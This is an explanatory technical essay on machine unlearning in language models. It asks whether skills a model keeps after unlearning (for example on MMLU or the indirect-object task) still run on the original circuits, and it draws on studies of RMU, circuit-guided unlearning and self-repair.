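# Whether skills retained after unlearning still run on a language model's original circuits

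## The question and the terms it needs

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge or ability and keeps the rest. Developers of large language models (systems that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word) use it for privacy and copyright reasons, and to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They judge the result mostly by test scores, which should fall on the unwanted material and stay the same on everything else. An unchanged score may come from the same internal computation as before, or from a changed computation that gives the same answers.

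In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They then trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to unlearn the hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Its accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%; guessing among the four options would give 25%. On MMLU, a general exam across 57 academic subjects, its accuracy fell from 58.5% to 57.0%.

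Besides scoring the model's answers on the lost knowledge, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer to see whether the right answers were still recoverable. These probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues measured the kept knowledge by scores on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Those scores don't show whether the unlearned Zephyr reaches its 57% on MMLU with its original circuits or with new ones.

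This kind of unlearning uses two sets of text. The forget set holds the data whose influence the developer wants to remove. For biosecurity, Li and colleagues used research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The retain set represents everything that should stay the same, for which they used Wikitext, a collection of encyclopedia articles. Training pushes the model's internal activations away from their old values on the forget set and penalises any change on the retain set. (Li and colleagues called their method CUT. Later papers cite the same work for a close variant, RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning.) A retained skill is any task outside the unlearning target on which the model scores about as well after unlearning as before, whether or not the retain set contains examples of it. For Zephyr, most of MMLU counts as retained, even though the retain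 set was made up of encyclopedia articles rather than exam questions.

The retrained model is a third model, besides the original and the unlearned one. It is often hypothetical, and is what a developer would get by training from scratch without the forget set. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, defines unlearning as approximate equivalence to this retrained model. By that definition, unlearning should weaken a skill that the model learned partly from the forget set. However, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) calls exact guarantees based on retraining usually infeasible for language models, and notes that recent work relies on benchmark metrics instead. Those metrics have changed little since Li and colleagues' work. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also reports accuracy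 on their hazard questions and on MMLU, and also uses Wikitext as the retain set.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token of the text. Researchers call this vector the residual stream at that position. It starts as the sum of a code for the token and a code for its place in the text. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added.

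Attention heads and MLP layers add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one (how strongly it "attends" to each), then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of what the stream holds at those positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into one number, called a logit, for every possible next token. A token with a higher logit is more probable. Because the outputs of all components are summed, quite different sets of components can produce the same logits.

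### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that causally accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example in a language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task was indirect object identification (IOI). In one example, the prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary".

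They measured success by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write into the stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Two other classes provide the same information indirectly: previous token heads mark the word after the first "John" as following a "John", and induction heads at the second "John" read that mark. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John", read what the earlier heads wrote there, and use it to reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name movers then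 attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Negative name mover heads lower the model's confidence in the copied name. Backup name movers, the seventh class, take over immediately and without further training when an experimenter switches off the regular name movers.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the identity of the repeated name (avoid "John") and the position where it first appeared (avoid the fourth word). Wang and colleagues found that both matter and that the position signal has the greater effect.

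When Wang and colleagues held every head outside the circuit at an average value, the circuit alone reproduced 87% of the logit difference, a share that researchers call its faithfulness. Their main analysis left the MLP layers untouched, yet knocking out every MLP layer after the first destroys the model's performance on the task. They also searched for and found sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more than it hurt the whole model, so the model has components outside the 26 heads that can help with IOI. Even this textbook circuit is therefore a partial description, and a comparison between two models that relies on such a description misses whatever it omits.

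A circuit is a list of parts and connections, and a mechanism is the computation they carry out. One mechanism in GPT-2 small finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it, and outputs the other name, but different parts could carry out the same computation.

### Three possible answers

Suppose someone makes GPT-2 small forget the plot of a series of novels, and its logit difference on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts is still about 3.5 afterwards. This could have happened in three ways, which the hypothetical examples below illustrate.

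When the components and the mechanism both stay the same, the original model's three name-mover heads still copy the name, and the same four S-inhibition heads still direct their attention. The weights may have shifted a little, but each head contributes about as much to the logit difference as it did before unlearning.

After unlearning, a skill may use the *same mechanism in different components*. Unlearning damaged one of the name movers because it also helped to recall the characters of the novels. As training went on, a neighbouring head that had done little for IOI learned to attend to the unsuppressed name and copy it. The model still finds the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the other, but a different head carries out the last step.

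A model can keep the same score with a different mechanism. For example, unlearning might disrupt the heads that detect repetition, so that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the identity of the last name mentioned and the name movers avoid that name. The rule would change from "output the name that occurs once" to "output the name that was not mentioned last". Both rules give the same answer on the standard prompts, where the subject is always both the repeated name and the last one mentioned. Many of the heads involved would be the same as before, so a list of components alone could fail to show the change.

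Rerouting refers to the last two cases, in which the model keeps its score after training but now relies on different components or a different mechanism for the task. Both have documented counterparts outside unlearning. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the IOI circuit through the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints. Individual heads gained and lost roles such as name moving, while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

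The standard example of a change of mechanism is a toy one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers a and b modulo 59, as one adds hours on a clock face. The networks place each number on a circle. Those that use the Clock algorithm add the two angles and score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. Those that use the Pizza algorithm start from the midpoint between the two numbers, and their score is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)). Both scores peak at the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza score only reduces the margin between the correct answer and the others when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, and a network can compensate by using several circles in parallel. The networks were trained separately and had different architectures, so the result shows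 that two mechanisms can solve the same task, but not how often training switches a model from one to the other.

Clock and Pizza may not be two separate mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out one abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, and differ only at a lower level. The same objection applies to the IOI illustration. The repetition rule and the last-name rule are one mechanism when described at the level of "output the name that is not the giver". A claim that a mechanism survived unlearning therefore needs to specify a level of description. For safety, the useful level is probably one at which the two candidate mechanisms would behave differently on some input that matters.

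### Why a benchmark score cannot settle it

Li and colleagues scored each multiple-choice question by checking whether the right letter had the highest logit of A, B, C and D. This ignores how far the highest logit was above the others. Averaging over thousands of questions can also hide large drops in individual subjects. Zephyr's 1.5-point loss on MMLU includes steep falls in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forgotten material. A finer score would fix both problems, but it would still measure only outputs, and all three answers above produce the right outputs.

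Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, shows how far the inside can vary behind similar results. Xu gave 500 IOI prompts to three open models with about a billion active parameters each. All three preferred the right name on at least 99.6% of prompts, with average logit differences between 3.64 and 4.00. Xu then switched off groups of heads chosen by their attention patterns:

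- In Pythia 1B, removing the previous-token heads cut the share of prompts on which the right name was the top prediction by 82 percentage points. In OLMo 1B, removing the same type of head raised it by 6.
- OLMo 1B depended most on S-inhibition heads, whose removal cost 32 points.
- OLMoE 1B-7B depended most on name movers, at 18 points. Removing its S-inhibition heads left the top prediction almost untouched but shrank the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, a large internal loss that an accuracy score would have missed.

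The study is a single-author preprint. Its three models differ in training data or architecture, so it does not measure what unlearning does to a single model. It also found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. That gap is wide enough to raise doubts about how comparable the prompts or the scoring are. The contrast among the three billion-parameter models does not depend on the 57% figure.

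Better-chosen prompts can help with part of the problem. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses a variant in which the sentence "Mary was happy" comes before John gives the drink. Both names now occur twice, so the repetition rule can't choose between them, but the last-name rule still gives Mary. When Wang and colleagues tried similar passages on GPT-2 small, the share of prompts on which it ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An unlearned model that had switched to the last-name rule should make fewer errors. But the experimenter has to guess the new rule before writing the prompts. Even well-chosen prompts may not distinguish an unchanged circuit from the same mechanism in new components, because the two can give the same answer to every prompt. Telling them apart requires intervening on the components, for example by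 activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input and measures the effect on the output.

Finding the same components active, such as attention heads, is also only weak evidence of a shared algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and ARC, a set of science questions. It also finds that circuits made of single neurons are more specific to their task.

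### Where the evidence comes from

Few researchers have run such interventions on a retained task before and after unlearning. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) write that interpretability work on unlearning in general is scarce because knowledge is hard to trace through a large model. Most existing work provides only indirect evidence about retained skills.

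Some of the evidence concerns the forgotten task. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how far circuits moved when a model unlearned either hazardous biology or a simple pattern-copying skill. They report this movement, called circuit distance, for the task being removed. For the retained task, a set of science questions, they instead report accuracy and the number of conflicts between its circuit and the forgotten task's circuit. Other evidence concerns ordinary fine-tuning, where the same paper reports that circuits shift even for tasks the model had already mastered. Ordinary fine-tuning has no forget set, so applying this finding to unlearning is an inference.

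Other studies compare the original and unlearned models without isolating a circuit. Zhang and colleagues deleted prompt tokens one at a time to see which of them each model's answer depended on. Their "retained" cases are questions about the target material that the model still answers correctly, not retained skills. *SIEVE* (2026) compares attention maps in a model that handles images and text, and finds them largely preserved in the last two layers. An attention map shows which positions a head draws on, but not whether the answer depends on that head. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) trains a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary fitted to the activations of both models together, and uses the features that differ to predict side effects of unlearning.

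Circuits can also guide where to edit a model. *CLUE* (2025) extracts one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, and uses the conflicts between them to decide which parts of the model to change. Extracting the retain circuit again after the edit and comparing it with the original would come close to a direct test of whether retained skills still run on the same circuit.

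## What unlearning training holds fixed on retained inputs

A common way to unlearn is to minimise a sum of two losses, where a loss is a number that measures how far the model is from what the trainer wants. In the general form that *CLUE* sets out, the total is

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

L_forget is low when the model gives the desired new response on the forget set, such as a refusal. L_retain is low when the model still gives the right response on the retain set, and λ sets how much L_retain counts. The formula does not refer to circuits. Whether a retained skill keeps its circuit depends on what L_retain measures, which weights the training may change, and how many of the skill's components the model also uses for the forgotten material.

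### Constraints on outputs

The simplest retain loss is cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss computed on the retain set. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. This loss falls whenever that probability rises, so it favors improving the model on the retained task over leaving it unchanged.

In the *CLUE* experiments, Zephyr-7B unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge with a retain set drawn only from Winogrande, a task in which the model works out which noun fills a gap in a sentence. Accuracy on that task rose from 72.9% to 99.2%, while average accuracy on a broad set of benchmarks fell from 62.4% to 45.8%. That set includes Winogrande in the format used by a standard evaluation toolkit, and the model scored only 61.0% on that version, so much of the gain was probably tied to the format of the training examples. A 26-point gain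 means the model was trained further on the skill, and that training alone may have changed the skill's circuit.

Some retain losses compare the model with a frozen copy of the original. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) lists two: the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence between two next-token distributions p and q is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. When the KL term is zero, the model gives every token, right or wrong, the same probability as the original does, which rules out the kind of improvement seen on Winogrande.

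Even so, the KL term constrains only the model's output. It stays at zero when changes inside the model cancel out in the summed logits, so either kind of rerouting can happen without raising it.

### A two-route example

A toy calculation shows how this freedom leads to rerouting. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model of any real network. A retained answer has strength a + b, because two routes through the network can support it. A forgotten answer uses only the first route and has strength a. In the original model a = 1 and b = 0, so the second route carries nothing. Unlearning minimises

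a² + 10(a + b − 1)² + (a − 1)² + b²

The first term is the forget loss. The second is the retain loss, with λ = 10. The last two penalise movement away from the starting weights, since a short training run seldom moves them far.

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 12a + 10b = 11 and 10a + 11b = 10, so a = 0.656 and b = 0.313. The retained output is 0.969, or 97% of its original value. A test of the retained answer would show almost no change, even though 32% of the output now comes through the second route.

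A heavier retain loss does not prevent rerouting. As λ grows without limit, the retained output returns to 100% and the second route's share rises slightly, to one third, because the loss constrains only the sum a + b. Penalising each route separately, with 10(a − 1)² + 10b² in place of 10(a + b − 1)², gives a = 0.917 and b = 0. Nothing reroutes, but the forgotten answer keeps 92% of its strength instead of 66%. A model with no second route would end at the same point. In this example, rerouting lets the model forget more while keeping its score.

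### Matching activations at one layer

RMU, which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) calls one of the most widely used unlearning methods, applies both losses to the model's internal activations. Let M_u(t) be the residual stream at token t, after some chosen layer ℓ, in the model under training. Let M_f(t) be the same vector in the frozen original. Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, write the two terms as

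L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M_u(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖M_u(t) − M_f(t)‖²

Here u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed during training, c is a scaling factor, and ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector. The total loss is L_forget + α · L_retain, where α serves as λ. Training moves the activations of every forget-set token towards the same meaningless point and keeps those of every retain-set token close to their original values.

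Versions of the method differ in the forget term but share the idea behind the retain term. In their CUT variant, Li and colleagues started from the original activation and added a vector that leads from "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic to "You are a novice at" it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes one variant that adjusts c to the size of the original activation and another that adds a random vector to that activation.

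Li and colleagues computed the loss only at layer ℓ and updated only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, which limits rerouting more than a loss on the model's output would. Layers below ℓ−2 keep their weights and inputs, so their computation is unchanged on any text. Layers above ℓ also keep their weights, and all their input comes through the residual stream at layer ℓ. If the retain loss were exactly zero on some text, only the three trained layers could work differently on it, and the other layers would match the original model head by head.

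In practice there are gaps:

- Within the three trained layers, the loss fixes a sum of contributions, as in the two-route example. The sum is a vector of thousands of numbers at every token, so a different set of contributions is much less likely to reproduce it than to reproduce a single answer.
- The retain loss is small after training, not zero, and it weighs all directions in the stream equally. A small error in a direction that a later head reads closely can change that head's behaviour more than a large error elsewhere.
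- The loss covers only the texts in the retain set. Li and colleagues had collected biology and computing texts for this purpose but got better results with Wikitext, since texts too close to the forget set risk teaching the unwanted knowledge again. The constraint is therefore weakest for the skills nearest to the forgotten material, which are also the likeliest to share components with it.

The user also chooses the layers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer and the set of trained layers separately, and each extra trained layer below the target allows more rerouting. Dosajh and Sanghi tried every set of three consecutive layers in a 16-layer model with a billion parameters. After unlearning, the model scored between 22.9% and 26.5% on MMLU for every set, about what guessing gives, so their comparison can't show which layers are safest for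 retained skills.

### Training only selected components

Other methods freeze most of the model and train only the components that seem to carry the unwanted knowledge. A frozen component's output can still change, even though its weights don't. For example, a frozen attention head downstream of a trained MLP layer receives a changed residual stream, so it may attend to different tokens and produce a different output. Chen and colleagues also found that located circuits move during training, so the components selected at the start can stop being the relevant ones.

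*CLUE* selects components by comparing the forget set's circuit with the retain set's. In both circuits, it tests how each component depends on the components that feed into it. In an AND relation, the component needs all of its inputs, while in an OR relation, any one is enough. Where the inputs add up, the method cautiously assumes that the retained skill needs all of them in the retain circuit, and that forgetting requires removing all of them in the forget circuit.

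The method then combines the two circuits into a single logical formula. Each component is either true (keep it) or false (edit it), the forget circuit's output must be false, and the retain circuit's output must be true. A solver looks for values that meet all these conditions at once. Suppose either A or B is enough to produce the forgotten answer, and the retained answer needs both B and C. Forgetting requires A and B to be false, but keeping the retained answer requires B and C to be true. No value of B meets both requirements, so the method labels B a conflict.

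Training then proceeds in two stages. The first trains the components that only the forget circuit needs, using only the forget loss. The second trains the conflict components on both losses. All other components stay frozen. Any pressure to reroute retained skills arises in the second stage, where the retain loss is cross-entropy, which constrains the model's outputs but not its internal computation.

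The formula can also allow a change to the retained circuit. If the forgotten answer needs both A and B while the retained answer needs either one, the solver may edit B and keep A. The model can then still produce the retained answer, but through only one of its two original routes. Under the method's standard, a skill is preserved as long as some sufficient part of its circuit remains.

The method also selects a large share of the model. In the cybersecurity experiments it changed about 58% of the parameters, compared with 76% to 90% for the four other localisation methods. Training only the conflict components in the second stage did improve the retained score. With SST-2, which tests whether a model can judge a sentence as positive or negative, as the retain set, accuracy after unlearning was 91.0%, 26 points higher than when the second stage trained all the weights.

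### Which part of a fact's route to train

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, chose components by their role in recalling facts. When a model completes "plays the sport of" after an athlete's name, early MLP layers first add the sport to the residual stream at the name, a step the researchers call fact lookup. Later attention heads and MLP layers then move that information to the final token and turn it into an answer, which they call attribute extraction. In Gemma-7B, linear probes for the right sport improved sharply in layers 2 to 7, so the researchers took these as the lookup layers.

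They then made models forget the sport of every basketball player, using cross-entropy retain losses on the other athletes and on general text. Each run trained a different part of the model. Two of these parts were selected using causal tracing and attribution patching, which score components by their effect on the final answer. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, and attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients.

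| Components trained | Accuracy on retained athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by attribution patching | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Selected by causal tracing | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Fact-lookup MLP layers | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| All MLP layers | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Training the lookup layers gave the best MMLU score, but scores varied by less than two points on both measures. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced facts instead of removing them, then checked similar facts that should have stayed the same. Training the lookup layers caused the fewest unwanted changes, by a slight margin. When the researchers repeated this check with a method that switches off individual weights, they found no significant difference.

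The retained scores barely differ, although the changes lie in different parts of the model. To locate the changes, Guo and colleagues used each approach to select about 6 million weights to set to zero when editing a set of facts. Selecting from the whole model removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads and 0.10% of those in the lookup layers, while attribution patching removed 0.60% and 0.12%. The researchers say that causal tracing also favours extraction, but it removed nearly equal shares of the weights in the extraction heads (0.11%), the extraction MLP layers (0.15%) and the lookup layers (0.13%).

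Extraction components probably serve many facts at once, so editing them also changes weights that retained facts rely on, even if the model still names the right sport. Editing the lookup layers leaves the extraction weights alone, but those layers also look up the retained athletes, and cross-entropy does not require those lookups to work as they did before. Guo and colleagues scored the retained answers but did not trace how the edited models produced them.

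### Projecting updates away from retained directions

A stricter method constrains the weight updates themselves. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output Wx. Before applying each update ΔW, the method removes the part that acts on input vectors from retained texts, so that ΔW·x = 0 for every such x. The updated matrix then gives the same output as before on those inputs, since (W + ΔW)x = Wx.

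If every trained matrix follows this rule, none of the model's activations change on the recorded texts. The first trained matrix produces its old output, so the next one receives its old input, and so on through the model. The original circuit therefore still runs on those texts, with the same components and mechanism. Activations on other texts can still change, except where they are combinations of the recorded ones.

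This protection may leave little room for forgetting. A few thousand tokens usually span every direction in the stream, so protecting all of those directions would block every update. A practical method has to protect only the strongest ones, which leaves the weaker ones open to change. In the two-route example, fully protecting the retained answer's route would fix a at 1, and the model would forget nothing.

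A looser kind of projection uses gradients instead of activations. It removes the part of each forgetting step that would raise the retain loss. For small steps, this keeps the retain loss steady and so protects whatever that loss measures. If the loss measures only outputs, the model's internal computation can change as much as it could under cross-entropy.

### How far forgotten and retained tasks share components

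Under any of these constraints, the pressure to reroute the retained answer arises because the forgotten answer uses the same route. If the forgotten answer in the two-route example used the first route at half strength, so that the forget loss was (a/2)², the second route's share of the retained answer would fall from 32% to 11%. If the forgotten answer did not use the first route at all, nothing would push a down and the second route's share would be zero. A heavier forget loss increases that share. With full sharing and a forget loss ten times as heavy, 83% of the retained answer would run on the second route, and the retained answer would still have 92% of its original strength.

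*CLUE*'s counts for Zephyr suggest that the forget and retain circuits share many components. Before the model unlearned cybersecurity, between 32% and 44% of its components were in conflict, depending on the retained task, and only 4% to 16% belonged to the forget circuit alone. For every task the two shares add up to about 48%, which is apparently the size of the forget circuit. A circuit that includes nearly half the model's components will overlap with almost any other circuit, so these figures may overstate how much the tasks have in common.

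After unlearning, the share of conflict components fell for all four retained tasks, including from 44% to 28% for SST-2 and from 44% to 16% for a task of evaluating true-or-false expressions. *CLUE* takes this as a sign that the forget and retain circuits moved and now overlap less. If the retain circuit did move, this would be rerouting on a retained task. But the share would also fall if only the forget circuit moved, which is likely in a model that has learned to refuse the forget questions. The published counts do not distinguish these cases. Accuracy also changed, rising by 18 points on SST-2 and falling from 55.5% to 50.5%, about chance, on the true-or-false task.

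The circuit for a general skill can also overlap with the circuit for memorised exceptions to it. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition and on questions that chain two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In the main experiments, 5% of the training answers were wrong. The models memorised the wrong answers and still solved new problems correctly. The circuit the researchers extracted for the new problems was often a subset of the one they extracted for the memorised problems.

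The memorised answers also depended on the general computation. On the two-fact questions, Du and colleagues erased the intermediate result (the name of Adam's mentor) from the stream. The model could in principle have recalled a memorised answer without that result, but erasing it made those answers substantially less probable. The erasure hurt the general skill more.

This experiment did not involve unlearning, and its models were tiny, with four or eight layers. For addition, the memorisation circuit also included a very large number of connections, which makes it less surprising that it contained the other circuit. Still, the direction of the overlap matters for unlearning. If the unwanted material uses every component that the retained skill uses, a method that selects whole components cannot find any that serve only the skill. But the unwanted material may also use components that the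 skill doesn't, and removing those could be enough to unlearn it.

Sharing components with a retained skill also need not prevent forgetting. In the addition models, the neurons that mattered most for a memorised answer kept nearly the same overall pattern of activity as before the memorising, but their activity changed on individual problems. One neuron that normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000 dropped from 2.07 to 0.18 on 3536 + 4028, for which the model had memorised 6108. When Du and colleagues replaced MLP activations with those from a checkpoint saved before the memorising, the memorised answers largely disappeared and accuracy on new problems was 100%. The general skill did not need a new circuit, because the memorised answers depended on small deviations within shared neurons. Because the swap relied on the earlier checkpoint, it shows that memorised answers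 can be separated this cleanly from the general skill, but not that training on a forget loss would separate them.

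## Compensation that happens without any training

A model can keep most of its score when a component stops working, even with every other weight unchanged, because later components respond to what is missing from the residual stream. Researchers call this self-repair, and unlike rerouting, it requires no training. If an unlearning update weakens a head that a retained skill uses, self-repair alone may preserve the score. A comparison of circuits would then show different heads at work, although the model had learned nothing new.

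Measuring self-repair takes two numbers. One is the component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the right answer. Since the final stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate this from a normal run without switching anything off. The other is the change in that logit when the researcher disables the component and lets all later layers recompute. If the later layers ignored the loss, the logit would fall by exactly the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

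change in logit ≈ −(direct effect) + self-repair

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, so self-repair made up the other 0.3. The formula is approximate because they disable a head by replacing its output with the output it produced on an unrelated text, and the direct effect of that replacement is only close to zero. The gap can also be negative when later components needed the head's output and do worse without it.

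### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in GPT-2 small while checking whether they had found every name mover. They knocked out all three they had found at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4. They then searched again for heads that wrote directly to the logits, found the backup name movers, and kept the eight strongest. In the intact model, four of these resembled ordinary name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses.

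Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off activations so the network learns not to depend on any one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, it disabled one whole attention or MLP layer at a time and recorded how the direct effects of the later layers changed. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add much more to the right answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster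 that grew new heads to replace those cut off.

The late MLP layers lowered the logit of the most probable answer in the intact model, and they responded to the disabled attention layer by lowering it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLP layers.

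A toy model by McGrath and colleagues distinguishes erasure from true self-repair. An early component writes x, which normally equals some value u, and a later one adds f, so the output is x + f. In erasure, the later component cancels whatever the early one writes (f = −x), so the output is 0 whether or not the early component works. In true self-repair, f is 0 while the early component works and u when it doesn't, so the output is always u. Disabling the early component leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but another component takes its place only in true self-repair.

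Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on general text by disabling single heads in several families of models. They found it for many heads in the later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the right answer became more probable without the head. They also remark, without a systematic test, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups. On the IOI task, damage to the heads that detect the repeated name might therefore affect the score even if damage to the name movers would not.

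### Rescaling and erasure

Part of the repair comes from arithmetic. Before the final matrix turns the stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer of a model with nothing else downstream, Rushing and Nanda derive

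change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect)

For example, if a logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 (invented numbers), the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect when averaged over many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

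Some neurons also erase part of what earlier components write, as the late MLP layers did in Chinchilla. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron reads that output and subtracts 0.7x. Disabling the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons do much of it. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron with the largest repair effect offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied with the prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have one simple mechanism.

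### Opposition that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the disabled component in the intact model, and that disabling it only leaves their effect unopposed.

Their main tool is a measure of how much of a component's signal an intervention takes away. They gave four models, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, pairs of statements that differ in one detail, one true and one false, and had the models judge each as true or false. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner statement, with m halfway between them. If the experimenter sets the neuron to some value v, the dose is

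λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value. A dose of 0 makes its value the same for true and false statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it normally has for the partner statement.

On this scale, switching a neuron off is a poorly controlled experiment because the dose depends on the text. Suppose the neuron's activation is 2 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, which pushes the model hard towards the wrong verdict. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +3, which strengthens the right verdict. Replacing the activation with one from another text, as Rushing and Nanda did, also gives a different dose each time, which may explain some of the noise they reported.

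Ahmad and colleagues then set the core to a series of doses and measured how much each of 81 later components (single neurons, or fixed output directions of a head or layer) contributed to the right verdict. For each one they fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core's signal is absent, and the slope γ is how strongly it responds to the core. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on only after a failure would stay flat at first and then jump.

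The neuron that subtracts 0.7x fits this description, with own = 0 and γ = −0.7x. At a dose of 0, it stops opposing the answer. At −1, it contributes +0.7x to the right verdict, but only because it still opposes the core, which now pushes towards the wrong verdict. An experimenter who measured only the two ends of the scale could easily mistake this neuron for a backup.

Components whose input weights aligned better with what the core writes also tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the link exists before any intervention, although the alignment predicted the components' contributions in the intact model about equally well. In the three models where Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30% estimate because they measured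 how far rescaling the whole logit offsets the loss of a head, while Ahmad and colleagues measured how much rescaling inflates the contributions of individual components.

The evidence covers one task at one answer position, and the law holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the large share of counterweights among them may not be typical. Of the ten heads they tested on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven followed the law, all of them counterweights, and three did not.

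A head can also have a negative slope without having worked against the right answer in the intact model. With own = 0.4 and γ = −0.4, a head contributes nothing at the normal dose and 0.4 when the signal is gone. Its response is linear, but in practice it is a backup.

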